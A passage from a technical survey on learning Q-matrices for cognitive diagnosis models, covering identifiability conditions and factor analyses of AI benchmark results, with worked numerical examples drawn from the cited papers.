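Each row predicts a success rate once we know what share of test-takers has each profile. With shares of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, all six predictions match. Nobody observes the shares, so the method looks for those that come closest to the observed rates:

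S(Q) = smallest possible distance between T(Q) × shares and the observed rates

The estimate is the Q-matrix with the smallest S. Suppose another Q-matrix wrongly lists B as the requirement of item 3. It still fits the rates of the four single items perfectly. However, its row for "items 1 and 3" is now identical to its row for "items 1 and 2", while the observed rates are 0.6 and 0.4. No shares can match both rates, so the smallest distance for these six rows is 0.16 instead of zero.

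To allow for noise, the method replaces each 1 in a single-item row with 1 minus the item's slip probability and each 0 with its guessing probability, then multiplies these probabilities to get the rows for combinations of items. The 2013 paper requires the guessing probabilities to be known. Its companion paper, *Learning Item-Attribute Relationship in Q-Matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models* (2011), estimates both guessing and slip probabilities by minimising the same distance. Given enough test-takers, and under conditions on the Q-matrix and the mix of profiles, this finds the right Q-matrix even in cases where the estimated probabilities are wrong. Both papers assume the number of skills is known.

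This method takes too much computation for all but small tests. A T-matrix with every combination of 20 items has over a million rows and 2^K columns. Searching all possible Q-matrices for 20 items and five skills would mean trying 2^100, or about 10^30. Liu, Xu and Ying suggest using only small combinations of items, or splitting the items into groups, estimating a Q-matrix for each and merging the results. The groups need some items in common so that the columns of their Q-matrices can be matched. The estimate would no longer rest on responses alone, but if experts can supply one item per skill that requires only that skill, the rest can be learned one at a time, which reduces the computation to roughly the number of items times 2^K.

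### Penalised likelihood

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Statistical Analysis of Q-matrix Based Diagnostic Classification Models*, avoid trying out Q-matrices one by one. They write each item as a regression on the skills and all their combinations. For two skills,

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × A + β₂ × B + β₁₂ × A × B

which is the G-DINA formula with log-odds in place of the probability. A DINA item that requires only A has two non-zero coefficients, β₀ and β₁. If the item requires both skills, they are β₀ and β₁₂. With a guess of 0.2 and a slip of 0.1, β₀ is −1.39 and the other coefficient is 3.58. To find the item's row in the Q-matrix, it is enough to find out which coefficient besides β₀ differs from zero. Statisticians have many methods for choosing variables in a regression, but here the variables are hidden as well.

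The estimate maximises

log-likelihood − number of test-takers × sum over items of (λ × sum of |β|)

The penalty sets coefficients with little support in the data to exactly zero, and a larger λ removes more of them. Because every DINA item has two non-zero coefficients, Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest adjusting λ for each item until two remain. For other diagnostic models that don't fix this number in advance, the analyst can fit the model with a range of λ values and choose the one with the lowest BIC, which falls as fit improves and rises with each added parameter.

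The calculation uses the EM algorithm, which updates each item's coefficients with a separate penalised regression. With K skills, the number of terms needed to compute the profile probabilities is proportional to test-takers × items × 2^K. For 1,000 test-takers and 20 items, that is about 20 million terms with ten skills and 21 billion with twenty. Chen, Liu and colleagues consider ten skills manageable, and already very many for a diagnostic test. They also found that the algorithm sometimes stops at a local optimum, especially when λ is large, and recommend running it from several starting points.

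### Sampling Q-matrices

Penalised likelihood produces a single Q-matrix without showing how certain each entry is. A Bayesian method starts from prior probabilities and estimates how probable each entry is given the responses. It usually uses Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn from its probability distribution given the responses and the current values of the other unknowns. Each round draws the test-takers' profiles, the entries of the Q-matrix, the probabilities of guessing and slipping, and the proportion of test-takers with each profile.

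Suppose an item currently requires A, and the sampler is updating the entry for whether it also requires B. Only test-takers who currently have A and lack B matter, because the others have the same chance of a right answer either way. These test-takers solve the item with probability 0.9 if it doesn't require B and 0.2 if it does. Suppose six out of ten solved it. Their answers are (0.9/0.2)^6 × (0.1/0.8)^4, or about 2.0, times as likely if the item doesn't require B. With equal priors, the sampler sets the entry to 0, meaning B isn't required, with probability 0.67. If seven had solved the item, that probability would be 0.99. After thousands of rounds, the share of rounds in which an entry was 1 estimates the probability that the item requires the skill.

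Templin and Henson used a Bayesian method in 2006 to check individual entries that experts were unsure about, while Chung and Johnson sample the whole Q-matrix. A sampler can reach Q-matrices that are impossible to distinguish from others, however much response data there is. Chen, Culpepper and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Estimation of the DINA Q matrix*, designed their sampler so that the estimated Q-matrix is identifiable. *Bayesian Q Matrix Estimation of Saturated Diagnostic Classification Models Using NIMBLE* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to saturated models, the class that includes G-DINA.

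To draw a complete profile of K skills, the sampler must compute the probability of each of the 2^K possible profiles for every test-taker in every round. It can instead draw one skill at a time, which takes less computation per round but may require many more rounds to explore the possible profiles. In the basic version, the analyst sets the number of skills. Extended samplers also estimate this number, adding or removing columns of the Q-matrix as they run.

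### One profile for each test-taker

Large tests need a method that doesn't go through every possible profile. Gu and Xu (2020), in *A Joint MLE Approach to Large-Scale Structured Latent Attribute Analysis*, estimate a single profile for each test-taker. They choose the profiles, the Q-matrix, and the guess and slip probabilities together to maximise the probability of the whole response matrix. As with joint estimation of the Rasch model, adding test-takers alone doesn't guarantee the right answer, but Gu and Xu prove that the errors shrink to zero if the number of items grows as well. If the number of skills is fixed and all items separate test-takers equally well, their bound on the error shrinks a little more slowly than one over the square root of the number of items.

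Their algorithm reuses the Gibbs step. In each round it draws fewer than ten samples of every entry in the profiles and the Q-matrix, averages them, and updates the guesses and slips. The computation per round grows in proportion to K, the number of skills, instead of 2^K, a difference of about 2,000 times for 15 skills. The analyst still has to supply K. Liu, Xu and Gu used a related stochastic algorithm to fit the profiles, discussed later, to AI models' answers on a mathematics benchmark.

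Gu and Xu tested theirs on simulated DINA data with guesses and slips of 0.2. Half of the items required one skill, a quarter required two and a quarter required three. Each row of the next table summarises 200 simulated data sets:

| Skills | Test-takers | Items | Runs with the whole Q-matrix right | Profiles entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 91.0% |
| 7 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 188 | 94.0% |
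| 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 185 | 67.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 191 | 95.5% |
| 15 | 2,000 | 200 | 166 | 70.9% |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 194 | 98.5% |
| 15 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 100% |

With 1,000 test-takers and 100 items, the Q-matrix is easier to recover than the profiles, because each of its rows is estimated from 1,000 answers and each profile from only 100. AI benchmark datasets usually have more items than models. The datasets in OpenEval cover far fewer models than the smallest of these simulations had test-takers, though some benchmarks have thousands of items. Each profile would then be estimated from many answers, but each row of the Q-matrix from few. Of the public collections, only the Open LLM Leaderboard has as many models answering the same items as these simulations had test-takers, and many of its models are closely related.

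With seven skills, 1,000 test-takers and 1,000 items, 188 of 200 runs recovered the Q-matrix perfectly, and the average share of correct rows across all runs was 94.1%. The other 12 runs therefore got only about 2% of the rows right on average. The algorithm seems either to find the correct solution or to settle on an entirely different one, so a single run is not enough.

All these simulations generated answers with the model that the method assumes. Gu and Xu also tried data generated with G-DINA. They still fitted DINA first, then held the estimated profiles fixed and ran a penalised regression of each item's answers on them. With 2,400 test-takers, 1,200 items and three skills, the DINA step recovered every profile but got 39 of the 3,600 Q-matrix entries wrong, and the regression corrected all 39.

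### Skills as levels: sparse multidimensional IRT

The same idea works for multidimensional IRT, which treats each skill as a level. The analyst estimates each item's weights on the skills from the responses, with a penalty on the weights' absolute values that makes many of them exactly zero. The non-zero weights show which skills each item involves, so their pattern serves as a Q-matrix.

The penalty also determines the direction of the skill axes. Suppose one item has the weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes the weights to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) and leaves every predicted probability unchanged. But it raises the sum of the absolute weights from 2 to 2.83, so the penalty is lower for the original version, in which each item involves one skill. Preferring that version is an assumption about the items, since both versions fit the responses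 equally well. If most items draw on several skills, the version with the most zeros can be wrong.

Averaging over skill levels takes even more computation than averaging over yes/no profiles. With ten grid points per skill, five skills require 100,000 combinations, compared with 32 yes/no profiles. Joint estimation avoids this averaging by estimating each test-taker's levels directly. Gu and Xu point out that with continuous levels, but not with yes/no skills, the weighted sums form a matrix of rank K, so K columns of levels and K columns of weights are enough to rebuild it. Analysts usually fit the model with several values of K and compare the results.

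A sparse set of weights indicates which skills matter but not how they combine, because the model adds their effects. This is less of a problem for finding the Q-matrix than for predicting answers. An item that strictly requires both skills A and B should get a positive weight on each, since having either skill is associated with a higher success rate. *Quantum Sparse Autoencoders for Q-Matrix Estimation in Cognitive Diagnosis* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Li, Ma and Xu showing that a model with only separate skill effects can recover which skills DINA items require.

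Zidan and colleagues used this idea in their baseline, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. It compresses each row of answers into K numbers through a single table of weights, with one weight for each item and skill. A penalty shrinks the weights, and every weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value becomes a 1 in the Q-matrix. They compared this baseline with a new version that compresses the answers with an eight-qubit quantum circuit and then runs a penalised regression of each item on the compressed values. Neither version enumerates the 2^K skill profiles.

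The simulated DINA data covered 60 conditions, with 5 to 25 skills, three items per skill, and 2,000 or 10,000 test-takers. The classical autoencoder got 13% of the Q-matrix entries wrong on average, and the quantum one 24%. The classical version's error rate rose from 9% when skills were unrelated to 19% when the correlation between them was 0.75. When skills are strongly correlated, few test-takers have one without the other, and those are the people whose answers show which skill an item requires. This matters for AI models, whose skills tend to be correlated. The quantum version missed about 46% of the true requirements. Its error rate hardly changed with the correlation but was higher than the classical version's throughout.

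### Choosing the number of skills

Most of these methods take the number of skills as an input, and the analyst needs some criterion besides fit to choose it. In a test without noise, a Q-matrix that gives every item its own skill reproduces any response matrix perfectly, because each pattern of answers becomes its own skill profile. But this Q-matrix does not explain the responses, since solving one item then has no necessary connection with solving another.

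BIC is one common criterion for choosing the number of skills. A DINA model with 20 items and K skills has 40 guess and slip parameters, plus 2^K − 1 free parameters for the share of test-takers with each skill profile. That makes 47 parameters for three skills and 295 for eight. With 536 test-takers, as in the fraction test, BIC adds a penalty of about 6.3 points per parameter, so the eight-skill model must improve the log-likelihood by about 780 over the three-skill model to offset its 248 extra parameters. A simpler model of the shares, such as one in which a single general ability makes every skill more likely, needs far fewer parameters and can change which number of skills has the best BIC.

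Another option is to hide some of the answers, fit the model to the rest with different numbers of skills, and choose the number that best predicts the hidden answers. This protects against fitting noise, but it doesn't ensure that each column of the Q-matrix represents a skill in the ordinary sense. Anything that links answers across items can improve the predictions, including a shared answer format or overlap between a benchmark and the training data of some AI models.

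### Learned and expert Q-matrices on human tests

Researchers can check an estimated Q-matrix against the correct one in a simulation, but for a human test they can only compare it with an expert's Q-matrix, which may also be wrong. The estimated columns have no names, so Zidan and colleagues match them to the expert's skills in the order that produces the fewest disagreements, which favors the estimate. If an AI benchmark has no expert Q-matrix, someone has to read the items assigned to each column and decide what they have in common.

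Chen, Liu and colleagues applied their method to Tatsuoka's fraction test, as did Chen, Culpepper and colleagues, and Zidan and colleagues included it among nine real tests. On the fraction problems, the classical autoencoder's Q-matrix differed from the expert's in 41% of entries, and the quantum version's differed in 37%. They missed only 20% and 18% of the expert's requirements, but added requirements in 53% and 47% of the entries where the expert had none.

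Across all nine tests, each autoencoder disagreed with the experts on about a third of the entries, and the quantum version came closer on six tests. However, the published error rates imply that a Q-matrix of all zeros would have come closer than either autoencoder on four of the nine. On the fraction test, for example, about 35% of the expert's entries are ones, so all zeros would have disagreed on only 35% of the entries. By comparison, Zidan and colleagues cite two experts who agreed on about 89% of the entries for a test from TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science education.

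Some disagreement with the expert's Q-matrix would remain even if the estimate predicted the answers perfectly. The expert Q-matrix in *Estimating CDMs Using the Slice-Within-Gibbs Sampler* covers 15 of the fraction problems and five skills. Nine problems require borrowing from a whole number, and all nine also require subtracting basic fractions and separating whole numbers from fractions. If we redefine "borrowing" to mean having all three of these skills, the nine problems no longer need separate entries for the other two. The new table differs from the expert's in 18 of its 75 entries, but it predicts exactly the same answers if the share of students with each skill profile is adjusted to match. Data from more students would not help choose between the two tables, unless the analyst had already ruled out the possibility that having one skill always implies having another.

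Disagreement can also come from requirements that the responses only weakly support. Gu and Xu analysed the answers of 1,010 Austrian fourth-graders to 47 TIMSS items from 2011. Each student had seen only about half of the items, and the method left the missing answers out of the likelihood. Each of the nine skills paired a subject (data, geometry or number) with a kind of thinking (knowing, applying or reasoning). The expert Q-matrix listed one skill per item. Gu and Xu started from this matrix and held nine items fixed so that the skills would keep their meaning, so they revised an expert Q-matrix rather than estimating one from responses alone.

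In the revised table, ten items required more than one skill, and each kept the expert's original choice. One item asks for the smallest number of games a football team could have played to reach 11 points, with three points for a win and one for a tie. The expert listed only reasoning with numbers. The revised table adds knowing and applying numbers, which is easy to believe. It also adds knowledge of data, which is harder to explain, and it adds geometry to a number item about how many cans someone must buy.

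Gu and Xu observe that applying geometry and applying number often appear together in the revised Q-matrix, and that students who have one of these skills are more likely to have the other. The geometry entry might reflect a real demand, such as reading a picture, that the expert overlooked. It might instead be a side effect of this correlation, since an unnecessary requirement changes few predictions when most students who have one skill also have the other. Or students may have used a different method from the expert's, a problem Tatsuoka had already noticed with fractions.

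We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the responses alone, even if one fits better. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, had language models draft Q-matrices from the text of a thermodynamics test and compared how well the drafts fit the answers of about 614 students. They treat better fit as only one source of support for a Q-matrix, not as proof that students think the way it describes.

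## When responses determine a unique skill structure

Collecting more responses can settle some disagreements about a Q-matrix but not others. If infinitely many AI models took the test, we would know the exact probability of every possible row of answers. A skill structure is identifiable if it is the only one compatible with these probabilities. If two structures give every row the same probability, testing more models from the same population won't help us choose between them.

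Having too little data is a separate problem from having an unidentifiable structure. Gu and Xu prove that, under their 2018 identifiability conditions, the probability of estimating the wrong Q-matrix falls exponentially as the number of test-takers grows. Repeated fits may produce different Q-matrices with either problem, so the two can look the same. But more AI models of the same kind are enough if data are scarce, while an unidentifiable structure needs different items, a different mix of AI models or an extra assumption.

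Responses never determine the order or names of the skills, but this ambiguity is harmless. The usual convention that having a skill raises the chance of a right answer prevents an analyst from swapping "has the skill" and "lacks the skill". Ambiguity is harmful when two Q-matrices make the same predictions but differ in which items share a skill or which skills an item requires.

### Two items and a missing profile

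Suppose item 1 requires skill A and item 2 requires A and B, with a guess of 0.2 and a slip of 0.1. In the population, 30% have neither skill, 30% have only A and 40% have both. Nobody has B without A. The table gives the chance of a right answer for each profile, with two versions of item 2:

| Profile | Share | Item 1 | Item 2 if it requires A and B | Item 2 if it requires only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
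| Neither | 30% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A only | 30% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Both | 40% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last two columns differ only for test-takers who have B alone, and this population has none. Both versions therefore predict that 69% solve item 1, 48% solve item 2 and 39% solve both. Adding more items doesn't help tell the versions apart, because there would still be no test-takers with B alone.

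The same ambiguity can arise when people with only B exist. Suppose they make up 10% of the population, and people with neither skill make up 20%. If item 2 requires both skills, the two groups are equally likely to solve each item. An analyst who wrongly believes that item 2 requires only B can count the 10% as having neither skill and still fit the data perfectly. Here, a third item that requires only B would reveal the mistake, because people with only B would solve it 90% of the time and people with neither skill 20% of the time.

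### The conditions for DINA

Gu and Xu state exactly when the response probabilities determine everything in a DINA model: the Q-matrix, every guess and slip, and the share of test-takers with each profile. They assume that the number of skills is known and that every possible profile occurs in the population. Under these assumptions, the structure is identifiable if and only if the Q-matrix has all three of these properties:

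- For every skill, there is an item that requires that skill and no other.
- After one such item per skill is set aside, no two columns of the remaining table are the same.
- At least three items require each skill.

Responses to five items are enough to determine a unique structure for two skills, A and B, if two items require only A, two require only B and one requires both. Twelve items are enough for eight skills, provided that eight of the twelve require a single skill each.

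An estimated Q-matrix that has all three properties can still be wrong if the assumption about profiles fails. In the two-item example, the wrong Q-matrix has more single-skill items than the right one, and it fits only because skill B never occurs alone. When a profile's estimated share is close to zero, the analyst should therefore check whether a different Q-matrix fits equally well.

#### Distinct remaining columns

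A long test can fail where a five-item test succeeds. Gu and Xu give an example in their 2017 paper with ten items, of which one requires only A, one requires only B and eight require both. Once the two single-skill items are set aside, the columns for A and B are identical. The true guesses and slips are all 0.2. Here are the true values in their example and a second set of values, worked out from their equations, that gives each of the 1,024 possible rows of answers exactly the same probability:

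| | True value | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 30% | 40% |
| B only | 40% | 30% |
| Both skills | 20% | 20% |
| Guess on item 1 (requires A) | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Guess on item 2 (requires B) | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The eight joint items only separate test-takers who have both skills from everyone else. Only items 1 and 2 can distinguish the other three groups from one another, and they give four equations for five unknowns. The choice between the two sets of values affects individual diagnoses. For a test-taker who solves items 1 and 2 and fails the other eight, the most likely profile is "B only" under the true values, with a probability of 0.55, but "A only" under the alternative, with a probability of 0.88.

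Gu and Xu simulated this test with 200 test-takers and again with 100,000. Each time, infinitely many sets of values fitted the data equally well.

#### Three items per skill

Two items that both require only skill A provide three success rates: one for each item and one for solving both. But the share of people with A, two guessing probabilities and two slip probabilities make five unknowns. With a third item, there are seven success rates and seven unknowns.

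Items for another skill can sometimes take the place of a skill's third item. If people who have B are more likely to have A, an item that requires B also provides some information about A. In a test with two items that require only A and two that require only B, the structure is identifiable unless the two skills are independent. *Blessing of dependence* (Gu, 2022) proves a general version of this result for any number of skills, again assuming that every profile occurs and that each item requires one skill. If only one item requires a skill, however, correlation with other skills isn't enough.

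Gu and Xu tried the four-item test with 100 randomly chosen sets of true values. The estimates generally approached the true values as the number of test-takers grew, but slowly when the skills were nearly independent. These cases still had the largest errors with 100,000 test-takers. A structure that is identifiable in theory can therefore need far more data than any AI benchmark has.

#### Single-skill items

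A DINA test can't distinguish people with only skill B from people with no skills unless it has an item that requires only B. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying sort skill profiles into equivalence classes, groups of profiles that give the same chance of success on every item. In Tatsuoka's fraction test, the 256 possible profiles fall into 58 classes. Only two of the eight skills, separating a whole number from a fraction and subtracting numerators, have items that require no other skill. An estimated 15% of students lack both, and the test provides no information about whether they have the other six.

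A standard DINA program still gives these students a profile, but that profile can depend on the program's random starting values. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying simulated 5,000 test-takers answering six items, with one skill that appeared only in combination with another. Over ten runs, 19% to 44% of the diagnoses for that skill were wrong. They then left a skill undiagnosed whenever the answer depended on assumptions about the population rather than on responses. This reduced the wrong diagnoses to 4%, but 56% of test-takers got no diagnosis for that skill.

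The Q-matrix can be identifiable even without single-skill items. *Characterizing Identifiability in Boolean Factor Models* (Lin and Xu, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for this and an algorithm to check it. For example, three items might require skills A and B, A and C, and B and C. Without slips or guesses, a person with two skills solves one item and a person with all three solves all the items, so nobody solves exactly two. If each item required a single skill and every profile occurred, some people would solve exactly two, so the absence of such people rules out that alternative. But a person with only A fails all three items, as does a person with no skills, so the responses cannot distinguish these two profiles even though the Q-matrix is identifiable.

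### Test-takers in order of strength

The assumption that every profile occurs may be the hardest to defend. It fails if skills always come in a fixed order, so that no model has a harder skill without all the easier ones. With ten skills, only 11 of the 1,024 profiles can then occur.

*Identifiability of Hierarchical Latent Attribute Models* (Gu and Xu, 2019) discusses an English grammar test that may come close to this case. The test has 28 items, and its Q-matrix covers three skills: lexical rules, cohesive rules and morphosyntactic rules (the formation of words and phrases). An earlier analysis of 2,922 test-takers found evidence that people master the skills in that order, which leaves four of the eight possible profiles.

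If the order holds strictly, everyone who has mastered morphosyntactic rules has also mastered the other two skills, so an item that requires those rules has the same predictions whether or not it also requires the others. Each such item therefore has four equivalent rows. Each item that requires cohesive but not morphosyntactic rules has two. The expert Q-matrix has 13 items of the first kind and five of the second, so under DINA it belongs to an equivalence class of 4^13 × 2^5, or about two billion, Q-matrices that all predict the same answers. Gu and Xu show how to compute the Q-matrix in this class with the fewest requirements and the one with the most. Comparing the two shows which entries are uncertain.

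In a population like this, each person's profile is effectively a position on a single scale, and each item's requirements set a threshold on it. The result is closer to a Rasch analysis with four steps than to a set of separate skills. The two billion tables would give different predictions for a new person whose skills didn't follow the order, such as someone who had mastered morphosyntactic rules but not lexical ones.

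AI benchmark results often have a strong general factor, as the next section explains, so some profiles may be rare or absent among AI models too. Even a few AI models with B but not A would make the two versions of item 2 distinguishable in principle. But OpenEval has roughly 67 responses per item, so if 1% of AI models have B alone, each item gets less than one useful response on average, and the analyst would also have to work out which AI model it came from. Correlation between skills can make up for a missing third item, but not if it makes AI models with B alone too rare.

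### Weaker guarantees for other models

The DINA conditions also apply to DINO. For G-DINA, Gu and Xu prove a weaker result called generic identifiability, which allows exceptions for special parameter values that a random draw would almost never produce. Their sufficient condition requires two separate sets of items, each with as many items as there are skills. Within each set, it must be possible to match every skill with a different item that requires it. Each skill must also be required by at least one item outside the two sets. None of these items has to require only one skill.

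G-DINA can do without single-skill items because it allows each skill to help a little on its own. An AI model with only skill B can then have a better chance on an item that requires A and B than a model with neither skill, so the item can distinguish them. It can't if having B alone makes no difference, as DINA assumes, which could easily be the case on a benchmark that scores only the final answer to multi-step problems. G-DINA is also stricter than DINA in one respect, since it needs at least three items that require each skill, even when skills are correlated.

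Gu and Xu simulated responses to five items measuring two skills and fitted all 121 candidate Q-matrices. When the true Q-matrix met their conditions for G-DINA, it had the highest likelihood of all the candidates with sensible fitted parameters. Another Q-matrix fitted better when the true one badly violated those conditions.

For partial-mastery models, which give each skill a score between 0 and 1, only sufficient conditions for identifiability are known so far. *Identifiability of Partial-Mastery Cognitive Diagnostic Models* (2026) gives conditions under which small changes to the parameters would change the predictions, but a very different set of values could still give the same predictions. The grammar test meets the paper's condition on the Q-matrix because it has at least three single-skill items for each skill. The fraction test doesn't, since only three of its 20 items require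 a single skill, but its model could still be identifiable.

### Rotating skills that have levels

Multidimensional IRT has a further ambiguity that yes/no profiles avoid. As in the earlier 45-degree example, rotating the axes changes the weights but not the predictions, because each item's weighted sum of skill levels stays the same. It also changes the skill profiles. Take two AI models and two items, and replace every pair of numbers (a, b) with (0.8a − 0.6b, 0.6a + 0.8b), which is a rotation of about 37 degrees:

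| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Skill levels of Model X | (2, 0) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Skill levels of Model Y | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Weights of item 1 | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Weights of item 2 | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

For Model X and item 1, the original sum is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2, and the rotated sum is 1.6 × 0.8 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 2. For Model X and item 2, both sums are 0. If both items have a difficulty of 0, Model X has a 0.88 chance of answering item 1 correctly and a 0.5 chance of answering item 2 correctly in both versions. But Model X is strong in the first skill and average in the second in the original version, while it is strong in both skills in the rotated version.

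Skill axes set at any other angle would fit the responses equally well. If the skills are uncorrelated and equally spread out, ten of them leave 45 angles free, one for each pair of skills. If the skills can be correlated, the analyst can also tilt each axis separately. Standard assumptions about the population, such as normally distributed skills, don't determine the angles, because a symmetrical cloud of points looks the same from every angle. Yes/no skills don't have this problem because a rotated profile, such as (0.8, 0.6), no longer consists of zeros and ones.

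Repeated fits can therefore produce different skill profiles that predict equally well. The profiles from IRTNet, a model covered later, also change when it is retrained. Analysts commonly fix the axes in one of two ways.

One way to make the skill structure unique is to choose anchor items, whose weights on all skills but one are set to zero in advance. Gu and Xu point out that factor analysis often uses this kind of requirement for the same reason. If item 1 must have zero weight on the second skill, the rotation in the table is no longer possible. When skills are correlated, each skill needs its own anchor. Choosing an anchor requires knowing that it involves only one skill, so the method no longer relies on responses alone.

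A bad anchor distorts the estimated weights of all the other items. Suppose the analyst anchors arithmetic with a word problem whose true weights are 0.8 on arithmetic and 0.6 on reading. The axis called "arithmetic" then mixes the two skills. A pure arithmetic item gets weights of 0.8 on arithmetic and −0.6 on reading, as if better reading ability made the item harder.

The alternative is the sparsity penalty from the previous section, which doesn't require labeled items. But when most items combine several skills, the sparsest solution may treat a common combination of skills as a single skill, and its predictions would be just as accurate.

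### Benchmark items that require many skills

AI benchmark items often require several things at once. Suppose that a benchmark consists of chemistry and law questions, and that a right answer takes reading comprehension, the ability to give the answer in the required format and knowledge of the subject:

| | Reading | Format | Chemistry | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry items | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
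| Law items | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With hundreds of items, it is easy to meet the condition that at least three items require each skill. But no item requires only one skill, and the Q-matrix columns for reading and format are identical. Some skill profiles may also not occur, since it is hard to imagine an AI model that knows law but can't read a question.

If every item in a benchmark requires reading, format and at least one of two subjects, chemistry and law, then 13 of the 16 possible skill profiles lead to failure on every item, apart from lucky guesses. A Q-matrix with only the chemistry and law columns predicts the responses as well as one with all four skills, because every item requires reading and format. With the two-column matrix, an AI model that knows both subjects but always uses the wrong format gets a profile that lacks chemistry and law. More questions of the same kind can't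 correct this, but questions that accept an answer in any format could.

If every tested AI model has a skill, their responses can't show which items require it. The skill's column in the Q-matrix could contain any combination of zeros and ones without changing the predicted responses. Liu, Xu and Ying describe the extreme case in which everyone has every skill, so all Q-matrices make the same predictions. They also note that if everyone has either both of two skills or neither, we can't tell whether an item requires one, the other or both.

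If all the tested AI models can read the questions and follow the format, the chemistry items work as single-skill items for chemistry, and the law items for law. The conditions then have to hold only for the skills in which the models differ. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying similarly advise test designers that an item that can't test a skill alone should combine it with basic skills that most people have. But the resulting profiles don't measure reading, and they would be misleading for a new AI model that reads poorly.

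Items that combine several advanced skills are a bigger problem, because multi-step mathematics benchmarks may have few items that require only one skill. For the 28 mathematical skills that Liu, Xu and Gu use, as few as 34 items could meet the DINA conditions, but 28 of them would each have to require a different skill and no other.

*SkillEval* (2026), which profiles language models with a Q-matrix based on skill labels, gives some idea of how many skills a benchmark item requires. Its 9,523 items had an average of 2.9 skill labels. After similar labels were merged into 100 skills, the average was 1.5, so at least half of the items that kept a label had only one. These items require a single skill only if the labels are complete and the merged labels describe the same skill. If the labels omit a skill that AI models differ in, such as handling long questions, an item with one label may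 still require two skills.

Skills with levels can also disappear when every item needs them. Suppose reading, chemistry and law are independent and equally variable, and each item tests either chemistry or law, giving reading the same weight as the subject. Two skills, "reading plus chemistry" and "reading plus law", are then enough to predict all the answers. A method that prefers sparse weights would find these two, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Reading would not appear as a separate skill, and the correlation could just as well arise because AI models that know more chemistry also tend to know more law.

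## What response-only factor models find in AI benchmark results

Factor analysis is a method for finding hidden skills that have levels, starting from correlations like the one between "reading plus chemistry" and "reading plus law". Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 together with a general factor of human intelligence, and psychologists have disagreed ever since about whether one general ability or several narrower ones describe people better. Published analyses of AI benchmarks also differ on this, reporting anywhere from one factor to eight.

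Factor analysis treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of hidden factors, plus a part that the benchmark shares with no other:

score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + unshared part

If scores and factors all have a standard deviation of 1 and the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. With a single factor, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. The analyst sees only the correlations and looks for the loadings that best reproduce them.

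The resulting table is laid out like a Q-matrix, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each factor, but each entry is a loading, which measures how strongly the benchmark depends on the factor, instead of a zero or one. Analysts don't have to define the factors beforehand. Each AI model's factor scores serve as its skill profile. As in multidimensional IRT, strengths offset weaknesses and the axes can rotate. Analysts usually choose the rotation that brings most loadings close to zero.

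An exploratory analysis estimates every loading from the results. A confirmatory analysis fixes some loadings at zero beforehand, usually so that each item loads only on the factor for its own benchmark, and tests how well that structure fits the results. Grouping items by benchmark then replaces an expert's Q-matrix, so a confirmatory analysis doesn't rely on responses alone.

### Whole benchmarks and single items

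Most factor analyses of AI models use one score per benchmark. Averaging over items reduces noise, which makes any general factor look larger. Suppose general ability accounts for 25% of the variance in each item of a benchmark, a skill specific to that benchmark accounts for 5%, and the remaining 70% is unrelated from item to item. In the average of 100 such items, the unrelated variance shrinks to a hundredth of its size, so general ability accounts for 81% of the variance in the average and the specific skill for 16%.

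Averaging also hides differences within a benchmark. In a benchmark-level analysis, models A and B from the first example, the arithmetic and history specialists, would have identical scores, and the 57 subjects of MMLU would become one column.

Single items keep these differences but are harder to analyse. An ordinary correlation between two items scored right or wrong depends on their difficulty as well as on shared skills, because an easy item and a hard one can't have the same pattern of successes. Analysts therefore use tetrachoric correlations, which estimate how strongly two continuous tendencies would have to correlate to produce the observed right and wrong answers. MMLU also has about 14,000 items, which form almost 100 million pairs, too many for a standard factor analysis.

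### Counts from one to eight

Two early studies, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023 and by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, found common factors behind language models' results on different benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac asked in their paper's title whether these factors indicated artificial general intelligence or achievement.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied Burnell and colleagues' approach to 156 AI models and ten benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. They used parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the factor of the same rank in random data, and kept only one. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level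 science test. A squared loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, and this share averaged 75% across the ten benchmarks.

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the results of 60 AI models on 44 tasks. Their tasks were more varied in format and included many older language tests, such as recognising paraphrases, judging film reviews and summarising news. Two language models proposed names for the factors after reading short summaries of the tasks with the highest loadings. The names include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

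These eight factors did not depend on a few AI models or tasks. When Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the AI models and refitted, every factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction, and removing any single task rotated the factors by at most 2.4 degrees. But some factors are weak. The strongest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any one task. Its second-highest positive loading is for MMLU, which mainly tests academic knowledge.

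#### Two abilities within MMLU

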